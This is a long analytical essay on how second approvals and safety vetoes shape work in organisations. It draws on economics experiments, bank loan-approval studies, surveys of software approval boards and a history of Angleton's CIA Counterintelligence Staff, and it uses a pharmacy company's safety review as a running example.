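Between 30 and 50 per cent of the players without authority, depending on the version, did not search at all, which was nearly always a mistake. Suppose the player with authority searches at 55 and the other player at 25. The second player's search costs him 1.6 points. There is about an 11 per cent chance (0.25 × 0.45) that he is informed and the first player isn't, in which case he gets his favourite card, which pays 30 points more than the face-up card. That is worth 3.4 points on average, so by not searching he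 gives up 1.8 points after costs. Players without authority searched even less than Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, while players with authority searched more than was profitable.

Fehr and colleagues suggest that people were avoiding regret. A subordinate who finds a good card and then sees the other player ignore it has paid for nothing, and he can avoid that by not looking. This differs from the resentment in the minimum-gift game, because the principal here starts with authority and an agent has little reason to feel distrusted when she keeps it. If regret is the right explanation, tactful reviewers won't help much. Telling the team early which kinds of design are likely to fail might help more, because less work would be wasted.

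However, when both players in this game were informed, principals with authority always replaced the subordinate's choice with their own. A safety office can't do that, so the finding that 30 to 50 per cent gave up probably applies more to a boss who redesigns everyone's work than to a safety office with a veto.

### Expecting to explain a decision

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgements to others. In *Accountability and the perseverance of first impressions*, Tetlock (1983) had people read the evidence in a murder case in different orders. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify it did not. People who found out only after reading the evidence also gave too much weight to what came first, which suggests that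 the advance warning changed how people took in the evidence and not merely what they said about it.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed many such experiments in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how they reached the decision than in how it turned out. People who know what the audience thinks tend to adopt its view, because that takes less effort than thinking the question through. People who have already committed themselves to a position look for arguments that they were right.

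The pharmacy company's review is badly timed by this standard, because it takes place in late February, a few days before the launch. By then the product team has chosen its 400 test questions and told customers the date. If reviewers ask how it chose the questions, the team will probably defend its choice. The team might instead wonder whether it had included enough patients who take five medicines at once if reviewers asked in November, while it was still writing the test.

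In Henry and Ottaviani's model, announcing a standard in advance encourages teams to gather more evidence. But a team that knows exactly what the safety office wants to hear may aim for that and stop thinking about other dangers. The office could perhaps get most of both benefits, more evidence and broader thinking, by publishing what evidence it requires but withholding its opinion of a particular product until the team has written its own assessment.

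Thinking more carefully doesn't always improve people's judgment, either. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to consider everything. A product team that expects a tough review might likewise produce a 90-page report in which three dangerous answers are hard to find.

### How far this is from a safety review

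The stakes in these experiments were small. Participants in the card game earned about 33.5 Swiss francs for an hour, and the Mechanical Turk workers got a dollar for roughly seven minutes. A player who stops searching for cards out of pique loses a few points, while an engineer who stops looking for a safe design may lose a promotion. Higher stakes would probably lead fewer people to give up completely, but they would also give people more reason to hide a fault. The agent has no fault to hide in either the minimum-gift game or the card game, so these games measure how hard people work under control and provide almost no evidence on whether a team would report its three dangerous answers.

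The players were also strangers. In the card game, they met a randomly chosen partner in each of ten rounds, so unlike colleagues at a company, they could not build a reputation for fair decisions or get even with a harsh reviewer later.

The most important difference may be that the agent's choices in these games can't hurt anyone outside them. An agent who gives 5 points instead of 25 leaves the principal a little poorer, and her only reason for imposing the minimum is to get more from him. A safety office has a better reason, because patients may be harmed, and engineers who accept that reason might not feel distrusted. Surgeons and airline pilots work under checks that they could easily find insulting, and professional norms presumably help them see such checks as part of the job. But pride in one's work could also make control harder to bear. On Mechanical Turk, the workers who had put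 in the most effort without supervision were the ones who cut back when the limit was introduced.

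## Measured effects of second approvals in banks and software

Banks offer better evidence than student games on how a veto works between colleagues. At most banks, a loan officer finds the borrower and a risk manager must approve the riskier loans. The two may deal with each other for years, and the bank eventually learns which borrowers stopped paying.

### Mortgages on either side of a line

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) measures the effect of a second approval by a risk manager, using about 75,000 mortgage applications to a European bank. According to Berg's 2014 working paper, loan officers had incentives to lend as much as possible, while risk managers had a fixed salary and took the blame when too many borrowers defaulted. The risk managers worked in one city, never spoke to applicants, and usually decided within a day or two from the documents the loan officer had sent.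 Their decision was final. In one case, a risk manager turned down an applicant after noticing that the file counted the same rental income twice.

Risk managers saw only the riskier loan applications. Of the loans they approved, 3.18 per cent defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81 per cent of the loans that loan officers granted alone. The higher default rate therefore does not show that the risk managers' review was useless.

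The bank's own rules allow a fairer comparison. Its computer rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 12 (worst), based on things like income and debts. From May 2009, for loans of 90 to 100 per cent of the home's value, a loan officer could approve applicants rated 5 or better alone, applicants rated 6, 7 or 8 also needed a risk manager's approval, and the bank refused anyone rated 9 or worse. Applicants rated 6 are only a little riskier than those rated 5, so without a second approval they should default slightly more often. If they default much less often, and nothing else changes between the two ratings, the second approval is the likely cause.

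| Rating | Defaults, February 2008 to April 2009 (no second approval) | Defaults, May 2009 to September 2011 (second approval from rating 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.36 per cent | 4.36 per cent |
| 6 | 14.15 per cent | 2.54 per cent |

Before the rule changed, borrowers rated 6 defaulted more often than those rated 5, as expected. Afterwards, they defaulted less often than those rated 5. Berg fits a trend to the default rates on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the trends at the cutoff. By this estimate, the second approval cut the odds of default by about two thirds. The main estimate uses only two ratings on each side, which are few points for fitting a trend.

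Comparing the two periods gives a second estimate. Defaults fell everywhere after May 2009 as the economy improved, and among borrowers rated 5 they fell by 53 per cent. If defaults had fallen by the same proportion among borrowers rated 6, their rate would have been about 6.6 per cent, but the actual rate was about 60 per cent lower. Berg's formal version of this comparison, which covers 31,603 loans, gives almost the same result.

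Both estimates would be wrong if the bank treated the two groups differently in some other way. Berg discussed this at length with the bank's staff to make sure, for example, that the bank didn't use the line to set prices. Other characteristics of the borrowers and loans didn't jump at the line.

Loan officers could also have avoided the risk manager by adjusting a borrower's figures until a rating of 6 became a 5. If they did this mainly for weak borrowers, the unchecked loans rated 5 would include more bad ones, making risk managers look more effective than they were. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg described a test for this kind of bunching as "borderline significant". But the bank had kept every figure the officers entered, so he could sort the loans by the rating that their first entries produced. When he did, the estimated fall in the default rate shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9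 percentage points, although the second estimate is less precise and passes only a lenient statistical test.

### Fewer loans, or better applications?

A reviewer can reduce defaults by refusing more people. At this bank, 28 per cent of the applications that needed a risk manager's approval ended in a loan, compared with 43 per cent of the others. These figures are unadjusted, so the gap partly reflects weaker applicants. Some applicants also turned down the bank's offer. Risk managers refused about one application in five.

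If second approvers halved the default rate only by refusing one application in five, the refused loans must have been three times as risky as the average application. The average default rate near the cutoff was about 5 per cent, so about 15 per cent of the refused borrowers would have defaulted within two years. If the number of loans fell by a third instead, that share would be 10 per cent. Berg starts a rough calculation from the one-third figure but arrives at 15 per cent, which fits the refusal rate of one in five.

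The refusals were probably good for the bank in either case. It expected to recover about 69 per cent of a loan of this kind after a default, so defaults on these loans would have cost it roughly 1.5 to 2.3 per cent a year, while its margin was about 1 per cent. But between 85 and 90 of every 100 refused borrowers would not have defaulted in those two years, so most of the individual refusals were false blocks.

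Risk managers may also have improved the applications they received. Berg compares them to the official who used to argue against each candidate for sainthood in the Catholic Church, and suggests that the Church rarely rejected candidates because the official's presence kept the other side honest. If risk managers have a similar effect, loan officers drop hopeless applications before anyone refuses them. That would fit the finding that risk managers cut defaults by half while approving four applications in five, but the slides list the evidence for this explanation as work in progress.

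The effect was about as large for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones, and Berg found no sign that it came from officers being too lenient with existing customers. Berg concludes that risk managers help because they have different incentives from loan officers. In a discussion of the paper, *Session on "Risk Management"*, DeYoung (2014) called the results large and very robust but wanted to know more about what explained them.

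The bank's risk managers also had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which kept them from protecting themselves by refusing everyone.

### What the approver gets to read

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) measured how loan officers' reports change when someone else must approve them. The study covered 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks gave to small businesses between 2006 and 2013.

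Each rating started with the business's accounts and repayment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions about the business, such as how good its managers were, on a scale from below average to above average. A computer combined these into a grade from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), which the loan officer could override by filing a report with reasons. For about three quarters of the ratings, a credit officer then had to approve the proposed grade and could change it. Loan officers knew in advance which ratings these were, because the rule depended on their own rank and on how much the bank stood to lose.

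Brown and colleagues compared each proposed grade with the one the computer would have given if the loan officer had answered "average" to every question and overridden nothing. Loan officers raised the rating by an average of 0.06 of a grade when nobody else had to approve it, and by 0.28 when a credit officer did. After adjusting for differences between clients and between loan officers, the gap is about 0.2, as if the prospect of review had led loan officers to raise one rating in five by a full grade.

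As far as the data can show, loan officers put no less effort into a rating when somebody else made the final decision, although Aghion and Tirole's model suggests they would. They answered "average" and overrode the computer about as often as before, so they seem to have used their judgement just as much, but more in the client's favour.

Credit officers corrected some of the inflation, lowering the grades they reviewed by 0.12 on average. The reviewed grades still ended 0.16 above the neutral starting point, compared with 0.06 for unreviewed grades. This suggests that a second approval can leave the final rating slightly more generous than no second approval, but these are raw averages and the reviewed clients were larger businesses.

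The credit officers mostly corrected overrides, which were easier to see, reversing about one in six. They rarely changed generous answers to the seven questions. Loan officers seem to have learned this. Those who had completed more than 22 ratings, the median number, inflated grades mainly through the questions, while less experienced colleagues relied more on overrides. A correction had no visible effect on the same loan officer's next rating. At the pharmacy company, if a safety office checks the number of dangerous answers, the product team might likewise shift its optimism to how it defines "dangerous".

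Inflated ratings can still be informative. If loan officers raise every grade by the same amount, the approver can subtract that amount. For two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could compare 3,889 ratings with later defaults, of which there were 161. Clients whose loan officers had raised their grades defaulted less often than their accounts alone would predict, and the pattern was about the same for reviewed and unreviewed ratings. Loan officers apparently had useful information about their clients and raised the grades of those who deserved it. The credit officers' corrections, however, had no detectable relation to defaults. Brown and colleagues conclude that the second approval did not make the ratings better at predicting default, but a study with only 161 defaults could easily miss a modest improvement.

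Their evidence on inflation is also less secure than Berg's on defaults. Three of the six banks required approval for at least 90 per cent of ratings and two almost never did, so some other difference between the banks may explain part of the gap. Only one bank had a real mixture of ratings that did and did not require approval. Its gap was 0.09 after accounting for loan officers' experience, which could be due to chance. Without that adjustment, the gap was 0.16 and statistically significant.

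The effect of a second approval probably depends a lot on whether the two people have different goals. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Mosk (2014) in which loan officers manipulated information less after the right to decide on loans passed from them to line managers with similar goals. At the six Swiss banks, by contrast, loan officers' pay and careers depended partly on how much they lent, while credit officers' did not.

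Replacing the approver with a computer that relies only on verifiable facts would not solve the problem. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* finds that many loan officers manipulate even this information, and weaker performers do it more towards the end of the year. The incentives behind this manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) by 1.5 percentage points.

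Banks can also rotate loan officers between borrowers, so that a different officer can report problems with a loan. Officers are reluctant to report trouble with a loan they handled earlier, since it reflects badly on their own judgement. Berg cites a study by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) in which rotation reduced this problem.

A second approval may have worked much better for mortgages than for small businesses because the reviewers could check the evidence themselves. Mortgage risk managers made a yes-or-no decision from income statements and house valuations that they could verify. For small businesses, credit officers were second-guessing a colleague's opinion of a client whom the colleague probably knew better. Brown and colleagues suggest much the same explanation. If so, a safety office will do better by reading all 400 of the assistant's answers than by reading the engineers'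 opinion of them.

### Whole banks in the financial crisis

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) built an index of how strong and independent the risk management function was at US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. For an earlier version of the paper, they collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to extreme losses, and better operating results and share returns.

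A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the company would have done well in the crisis even without the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly deal with this by comparing each company with itself in different years between 2000 and 2008, which removes permanent differences between companies, such as a conservative tradition. They find that a stronger risk function was associated with lower risk, and that this still held when they allowed for the possibility that risk-taking also shapes the controls. The comparison can't fully rule out that a new, more careful chief executive strengthened the risk function and cut back on risky lending in the same year.

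Strong oversight could lead some banks to take more risk. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, a working paper on the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's website, points out that a bank may realise it has been too cautious, and take more risk because it trusts its risk committee and chief risk officer. A bank that trusts them too much could take too much risk by mistake.

The index also describes how a company organises risk management as a whole. A risk officer can score well on strength and independence through seniority or access to the board, so the results are only indirect evidence about a veto over individual projects.

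### Approval boards for software

Many software companies require someone outside the development team, such as a senior manager or a committee known as a change advisory board, to approve a change before it reaches customers. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme, has surveyed people who build and run software about such rules. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reported that teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, and that their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. It concluded that this kind of approval was worse than none. DORA's 2019 report also linked formal outside approval to slower delivery, and found no evidence that it reduced failures.

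A board with two minutes for each change can't read the code. If it meets once a week, teams may save up small changes and release them together, which makes a fault harder to trace. DORA recommends that developers review each other's changes, with automated tests to catch common faults.

The surveys are better evidence about speed than about failures. People who wait for approval every week probably have a fair idea of how long it takes. But the same person usually reports both the approval rule and the failure rate, often from memory, and someone who dislikes the board may describe everything connected with it too negatively.

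How survey results should be interpreted also depends on why companies set up boards. Suppose half of all companies start with a failure rate of 20 per cent and set up boards, which reduce it to 10 per cent. The other half have always had a failure rate of 10 per cent and never set up boards. A survey would find the same failure rate in both groups, even though each board had halved its company's failures.

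In the mortgage data, similarly, the loans that risk managers approved had a slightly higher default rate than the rest, and a survey of banks might have found nothing more. Only the comparison at the line showed that the risk managers had probably cut defaults by more than half. The DORA surveys therefore give a company good reason to doubt its approval board, but they don't show that the board prevents no failures.

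A large software company could measure how board approval affects failures by copying the bank. It could have a computer score the risk of every change, send only those above a cutoff to the board, and compare failures just above and just below the cutoff. Developers, like loan officers, would be tempted to adjust their entries, so the company would need to keep the first version of each form.

### Harms too rare to count

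These comparisons work because borrowers often default and software changes often fail. A bank needs about 1,100 loans with a second approval and 1,100 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that the approval halves a 4 per cent default rate. If one launch in 10,000 causes severe harm, the same chance of detecting a halving requires about 470,000 launches in each group. The pharmacy company, at forty launches a year, would need almost 12,000 years to reach that number for one group.

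The rarity of some harms also makes the reviewer's job harder. A bank sees within two years whether its risk managers let through too many bad loans, and can use that experience to decide roughly what share of applications to accept. A safety reviewer who worries about a one-in-10,000 harm may never learn whether any of her refusals prevented one. The company can count common faults instead, such as wrong doses in a test, but a reviewer who is good at catching those may still miss an unusual and much worse fault.

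Companies can measure changes in reporting without waiting for harm. Brown and colleagues would have found the same inflated grades even if every client had repaid in full. The pharmacy company could ask teams to grade the risk of their own minor updates, choose at random which grades the safety office must approve, and tell each team beforehand whether its grade needs approval. If the teams that expect a review give noticeably better grades, the office will know roughly how much to discount those grades.

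## The CIA Counterintelligence Staff, 1954–1974

Intelligence agencies get much slower feedback than banks. An agency may take decades to learn whether a foreign agent was genuine, and may never be sure. From 1954 to 1974, the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff, led throughout by James Angleton, was responsible for judging whether agents were genuine. A Soviet officer who offered secrets to the CIA might be sincere, or the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, might have sent him to mislead the Americans. CIA officers called a false volunteer a provocation and a source's genuineness his bona fides.

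### A reviewer with one-way access

The CIA's geographical divisions recruited and ran their own agents. *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014) collects the talks from a conference on Angleton, including one in which David Robarge, the CIA's chief historian, explained why Angleton wanted someone else to vet those agents. A field officer was in effect rewarded for each report, so he had little reason to doubt his own sources. Angleton wanted a central staff that answered to the director. Banks separate risk managers from loan officers for much the same reason. According to Edward Epstein, a journalist who met Angleton about eighty times, the staff grew from twenty or thirty people to three or four hundred.

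The staff's formal role was narrow. *In His Defector He Trusted*, a CF2R essay by the French historian Gérald Arboit, reports that the Soviet division handled defectors and the staff ruled on whether they were genuine. Epstein told Hoffman and Ostermann's conference that when the staff withheld its approval, the source's reports went out with a label warning that nobody had yet established his bona fides. Such a label lets an operation continue but gives readers a reason to ignore its reports.

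*A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011), a CIA study that the agency declassified in 2019, reports that the staff could also read all the Soviet division's operational files, while the division had no insight into the staff's work. The usual complaint about risk functions is that they can't see enough of the work they oversee, but here the overseen team couldn't examine the reviewer's evidence.

Angleton had seen this arrangement in London, where he served in X-2, the counterintelligence branch of America's wartime intelligence service. The British had caught virtually all the German agents in Britain and used many of them to send false reports home, in an operation called Double Cross. Because the British could read much of Germany's coded radio traffic, they could tell which false reports the Germans believed. Very few people knew about this work. Royden writes that the officers in charge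 had "virtual veto authority" over other British intelligence activities. X-2 could also approve or reject American agents in the field without giving a reason.

It is less clear that Angleton had a veto at the CIA. Some writers claim that he received copies of all operational cables so that he could veto recruitments and suppress reports from sources he distrusted. In *The James Angleton Phenomenon*, Robarge (2009) lists this claim among several familiar stories about Angleton, including one that he effectively shut down operations against the Soviet Union for years. Robarge concludes that none of these stories is completely true or demonstrable, which means each could still be partly true.

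The staff's formal authority may therefore have been closer to an advisory review than to a veto, but in practice it had considerable authority. Two directors of the CIA, Allen Dulles and Richard Helms, shared Angleton's view of the importance of counterintelligence and protected him. Few other people knew enough about his cases to argue with him.

### How suspicion became a theory

Angleton had good reasons to expect deception. In the 1920s the Soviet secret police controlled a supposed monarchist opposition group, the Trust, which Western intelligence services secretly supported until the police arrested its leaders. Between 1948 and 1952 Poland's communist intelligence service did much the same with WiN, a resistance organisation that had American and British backing. Kim Philby, the British liaison officer in Washington from 1949 to 1951, was a KGB agent. He made 113 recorded visits to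 the CIA and met Angleton on 22 of them, and Royden thinks it highly likely that they had many more meetings of which no record survives.

Angleton combined these cases with what he had learned from Double Cross. A service that sends out false agents needs to know whether the other side believes them. The British had found out from German radio traffic, and Angleton told his staff in 1966 that the KGB found out from moles, Soviet agents inside the CIA. A large deception therefore implied that there were moles. They would betray any genuine Soviet volunteer, who would then come under KGB control, so the CIA could have no valid Soviet sources. Angleton could reach this conclusion without finding a mole.

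The theory's main witness was Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer who defected in Helsinki in December 1961. He brought 23 KGB documents and a lead to one Soviet agent in the CIA, code-named Sasha, who had worked in Germany. At first he claimed no knowledge of other moles in the CIA, and Royden reports that he ruled out a KGB agent at the level of a country desk. In August 1962 he reportedly said that the split between the Soviet Union and China was real. One of his questioners speculated that the split might be a deception, and Golitsyn soon began to say that it was. By December he was telling the director of the CIA that the Cuban missile crisis had also been a deception.

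Golitsyn also demanded access to CIA files. The CIA refused at first, but Angleton took control of Golitsyn's case in 1963 and supported the request. In October 1964 Golitsyn named five CIA employees as moles and said there could be thirty. Only the Sasha lead came from secrets he had learned in the KGB. Royden traces the other accusations to Golitsyn's general knowledge of KGB methods and his reading of the CIA's own files, and suspects they rested on what Angleton already believed. If so, Golitsyn's testimony gave the theory no independent support.

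### Penkovsky, Nosenko and a test nobody could pass

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, spied for Britain and the United States, reporting on Soviet intentions over Berlin and during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet authorities arrested him in autumn 1962 and executed him in May 1963. Angleton seems to have accepted him at first, but he changed his mind after Golitsyn read the Penkovsky files in Britain in 1963 and declared him a provocation. Golitsyn thought the missile crisis itself was staged, so Penkovsky's help in resolving it would hardly have persuaded him that Penkovsky was genuine.

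The case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB captain, did more damage. He approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and identified a KGB agent in the British Admiralty, which convinced the officer who reported the meeting that Nosenko was genuine. When he defected in January 1964, he said he had been responsible for the KGB's handling of Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, during Oswald's years in the Soviet Union. He also said the KGB had never recruited Oswald, a claim the CIA badly needed to verify.

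Angleton and Golitsyn quickly decided that Nosenko was a provocation. Golitsyn held it against Nosenko that he had never heard of a grand deception plan. But as Royden told Hoffman and Ostermann's conference, a mid-level officer would almost certainly not have known of such a plan even if it had existed. When later KGB sources said that Nosenko was genuine, Golitsyn took this as proof that they were provocations too.

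An example with invented numbers shows how this reasoning makes evidence useless. Suppose a reviewer gives a volunteer a 50 per cent chance of being genuine, and the volunteer then exposes a real KGB agent. If 80 per cent of genuine volunteers could do this, but the KGB would allow only 10 per cent of its false volunteers to do it, the chance that he is genuine rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent. But if the reviewer thinks the KGB would allow 80 per cent of its false volunteers to do it, the chance stays at 50 per cent however many agents the volunteer exposes, unless the reviewer accepts that the KGB limits what it will give up. And if the reviewer thinks that only a false volunteer would vouch for Nosenko, he will give a genuine volunteer who does so no chance of being genuine.

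Angleton came to reject a series of sources in this way, as Royden describes.

| Source | What he gave the West | Angleton's view | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michal Goleniewski, Polish intelligence | Leads to KGB spies in British and West German intelligence | Never accepted him | The spies proved to be real |
| Oleg Penkovsky, Soviet military intelligence | Soviet intentions over Berlin and Cuba | Accepted him, then changed his mind in 1963 | The Soviet Union executed him |
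| Yuri Nosenko, KGB | Information on some 2,000 KGB officers | Provocation | The CIA and FBI cleared him in 1968 |
| Dmitri Polyakov, Soviet military intelligence | Years of highly productive reporting | Double agent | The Soviet Union executed him after two American traitors confirmed his spying |
| Aleksei Kulak, KGB | Reports that the FBI trusted | Provocation | He escaped arrest and reportedly died of natural causes |

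Kulak is the least clear case, since he may have been a lucky spy or a false one with nothing to fear.

The CIA confined Nosenko from 1964 to 1967, for much of that time in near-total isolation, and tried to make him confess. Before his first lie-detector test, someone told the examiner that Nosenko was a provocation and that the purpose of the test was to break his story. The examiner accused him of lying in every answer. Years later, reviewers of the charts found no sign of deception in his responses to several key questions, although he had lied about his rank and some other minor matters.

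Speakers at Hoffman and Ostermann's conference disagreed about who ordered Nosenko's imprisonment, for which Angleton often gets the blame. The historian John Prados said that the Soviet division's chief, David Murphy, and his deputy, Tennent Bagley, handled Nosenko, while the staff had an advisory and supervisory role. That role was enough to keep the case open. When Helms, then head of clandestine operations, moved to close it in 1964, Angleton appealed to the CIA's deputy director for more time, and Helms backed off. Helms tried again about eighteen months later, with the same result.

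The first protest came from Leonard McCoy, a senior reports officer in the Soviet division who had seen the Nosenko material. In December 1965 he wrote a 31-page paper arguing that Nosenko was genuine. Murphy rejected it, and in April 1967 McCoy bypassed him and went to Helms, who was now director. That October the CIA moved the case to its Office of Security, which took a year to conclude that Nosenko was who he said he was and had held the KGB posts he claimed. These questions were narrower than whether Moscow had a master plan, and investigators had some hope of answering them. Angleton was still objecting in January 1969, arguing that accepting Nosenko would mean repudiating Golitsyn.

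### The mole hunt and the Soviet division

In November 1964 the CIA and the FBI began a joint investigation of the people Golitsyn had named. The FBI decided he was unreliable and withdrew after three months, but the CIA continued. Investigators reportedly went through the files of scores of officers.

Peter Karlow was an earlier victim. Golitsyn remembered Sasha's name as Polish-sounding and beginning with K, and he picked Karlow's original surname, Klibanski, from a list of employees. In 1963 the FBI concluded that Karlow was not Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway, reportedly at Angleton's urging. Sasha turned out to be Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had already stopped working for the CIA. The career of Richard Kovich, an officer in the Soviet division, stalled although nobody ever found evidence against him. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's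 family.

Golitsyn also put the head of the CIA's Moscow station on his list of suspected moles. In 1963 a former KGB officer had passed about a hundred pages of secret documents to the American embassy. A diplomat there thought they were a provocation and ordered them returned to the Soviet government, but the station chief photocopied them first. A later CIA review found that the documents came from a genuine volunteer.

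Murphy himself fell under suspicion, apparently in part because he had refused to show Golitsyn some of the division's files, though a team under review may have good reasons to refuse such a request. The FBI saw no reason to investigate him, and Angleton's own staff cleared him in 1970. Angleton still distrusted him, and told the head of French intelligence that Murphy, by then the CIA's station chief in Paris, was a Soviet agent.

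Yet Murphy had believed in the theory. According to Royden, his division was on record in 1966 as believing that Nosenko and at least twelve other Soviet informants or volunteers were provocations, and in 1967 it produced a 125-page study of Soviet provocation. The staff did not need to overrule a division that already agreed with it, so a count of vetoes would have shown very little. The division may have adopted the staff's known opinion, as people adopted their audience's opinion in the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed.

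Other officers were afraid. Ronald Kessler, a journalist, told Hoffman and Ostermann's conference that several distinguished CIA officers had described Angleton as a menace. They said he had kept them from developing sources in the Soviet Union, because everybody feared making a mistake that he would pounce on. If they were right, officers were holding themselves back. Even Bagley, Angleton's friend and one of his firmest defenders, said that he kept too much to himself and made some colleagues' jobs harder.

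Officers who didn't fear the staff often found it baffling. Robarge quotes David Atlee Phillips, a CIA officer who compared Angleton to the Delphic oracle. Angleton's pronouncements, which Phillips and his colleagues seldom claimed to understand fully, were "accepted on faith anyway". William Colby, when he ran the CIA's operations, called Angleton "an institution", according to *Cold Warrior* (1991) by the BBC journalist Tom Mangold. Mangold concluded that Angleton had damaged counterintelligence in several Western services. Robarge considers the book the most factually detailed and thoroughly researched study of Angleton, but also a "prosecution's brief" that decides every either-or question against him.

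Clare Petty, who had worked on Angleton's staff and accepted his theories, eventually concluded that Angleton himself was either a fraud or a KGB agent. Nobody has made a good case for this, but Petty's reasoning was no worse than that behind the case against Murphy.

### Did operations stop?

Veterans told Royden that Angleton's position paralysed operations against the Soviet Union. Prados went further at Hoffman and Ostermann's conference, saying that the CIA developed no significant Soviet sources between 1960 and 1975 and at least ten in the next decade. His first figure seems too low. Penkovsky was active until 1962, and the CIA ran Polyakov, whom the FBI had recruited, in Rangoon from 1965 to 1968 and in New Delhi from 1973. Polyakov's case also counts against the idea that Angleton could veto whatever he liked, because the CIA kept running Polyakov for years while Angleton insisted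 that he was false.

Bagley called the Soviet division's alleged paralysis "pure invention" and said the CIA turned away no defectors in Angleton's time. He had been the division's deputy head and had handled Nosenko, so his own reputation was at stake. Robarge, who had less to defend, told the same Hoffman and Ostermann conference that internal documents show the division was "alive and kicking" throughout the period, although there were warnings that its activity was declining and its officers had grown suspicious.

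The critics' evidence is less independent than it looks. Royden relied mainly on internal papers by officers who had worked with Angleton or in Soviet operations, several of them written soon after his dismissal. He also interviewed Burton Gerber, a veteran of East European operations who himself later spoke at the conference about the paralysis. Robarge makes a similar complaint about a chapter in an official history of Helms's years as director. The chapter drew on critical internal surveys and on retirees who mostly disliked Angleton. Robarge adds that many records of Angleton's freelance activities were destroyed after Angleton left.

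The fullest account of the staff is a history by Cleveland Cram, a retired CIA officer, which the public could not read. *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (The Intercept, 2018) reports that Cram began it in 1978 and expected to finish in a year, but it took six years and filled twelve volumes of 300 to 400 pages each. Cram also wrote *Of Moles and Molehunters* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1993), a public survey of books on counterintelligence, in which he warns that secrecy rules prevent him from giving the source of some of his statements.

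Soviet operations probably continued, with officers proposing fewer recruitments and trusting their recruits less. A yearly count of proposals and refusals would settle much of the argument, but none of these accounts provides one.

Robarge divides Angleton's career in two. Until the early 1960s, in his view, Angleton and his staff were a useful voice of caution in an agency desperate for news from behind the Iron Curtain and inclined to believe anyone who brought it. For about ten years after that, they did more harm than good. Robarge also credits the staff with helping to expose Soviet spies in several Western countries, and says Sasha was the only known Soviet penetration of the CIA while Angleton was in charge. He considers it arguable how much of this was Angleton's doing. Bagley disagreed about the number of penetrations, and thought that at least two other moles had since come to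 light. Overall, Robarge judges that the harm outweighed the good.

### The veto, the secrecy, the tenure and the theory

The best evidence on what caused the harm comes from Eastern Europe. Gerber told Hoffman and Ostermann's conference that the paralysis was largely confined to operations against the Soviet Union. He said that in ten years of work on East European targets, he knew of no operation that the staff had seriously challenged, and that the operations produced excellent intelligence. Bagley, who disagreed with Gerber about the Soviet operations, agreed with him about the East European ones.

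The staff had the same chief and presumably much the same powers over Soviet and East European operations, but any Soviet case that touched on Nosenko or the deception plan had to fit the theory. This suggests that a strong reviewer did not by itself paralyse operations. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the staff may have left East European operations alone out of lack of interest. Robarge faults Angleton for largely ignoring the East German and Czech services. The staff also did not leave East European cases alone entirely, since Angleton refused to accept Goleniewski, a Pole.

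Others besides Angleton came to believe theories like his. At the CIA, Murphy and Bagley, who had different jobs, came to share his view of Nosenko. In 1943 a KGB counterintelligence expert, Elena Modrzhinskaya, became convinced that Philby was working for the British. Her superiors accepted this and told their London office that Philby and four other agents, among the best the KGB ever had, were under British control. Royden took the story from a book by Genrikh Borovik, who had seen the KGB's file on Philby. It suggests that, even in very different organisations, people whose job is to look for deception can talk themselves into rejecting excellent sources.

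Long tenure probably mattered because it gave Angleton past judgments to defend. The Office of Security, which had no stake in Golitsyn, reversed the verdict on Nosenko within a year. If Robarge is right that the staff's first years were its best, though, Angleton's time in the post was not harmful from the start. A new chief in 1965 might have dropped Golitsyn, but the job might have gone to Murphy, who would have kept him at that point.

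Secrecy made mistakes last longer because the people who could have corrected them did not see the evidence. McCoy formed his own opinion once he had seen the Nosenko material. But Murphy, his chief, drew the opposite conclusion from the same material, so wider access to the files would not have been enough. Someone like McCoy also needed a way to take his disagreement to someone above his chief.

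Angleton's conviction that Penkovsky was a fraud could do harm because he had the power to act on it. He could attach a warning to a source's reports, open a colleague's personnel file and take his objections to the top of the agency, and no rule required him to say what evidence would change his mind. The staff also had little to lose from a false block, and in the economic models that tends to produce too many false blocks.

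### After Angleton

Colby, by then director, forced Angleton out in December 1974, just as the *New York Times* exposed the CIA's domestic operations. Royden reports that the accusation against Murphy was apparently the final straw. George Kalaris, the staff's new chief, found its files so disorganised that he wondered how anyone could have drawn conclusions from them.

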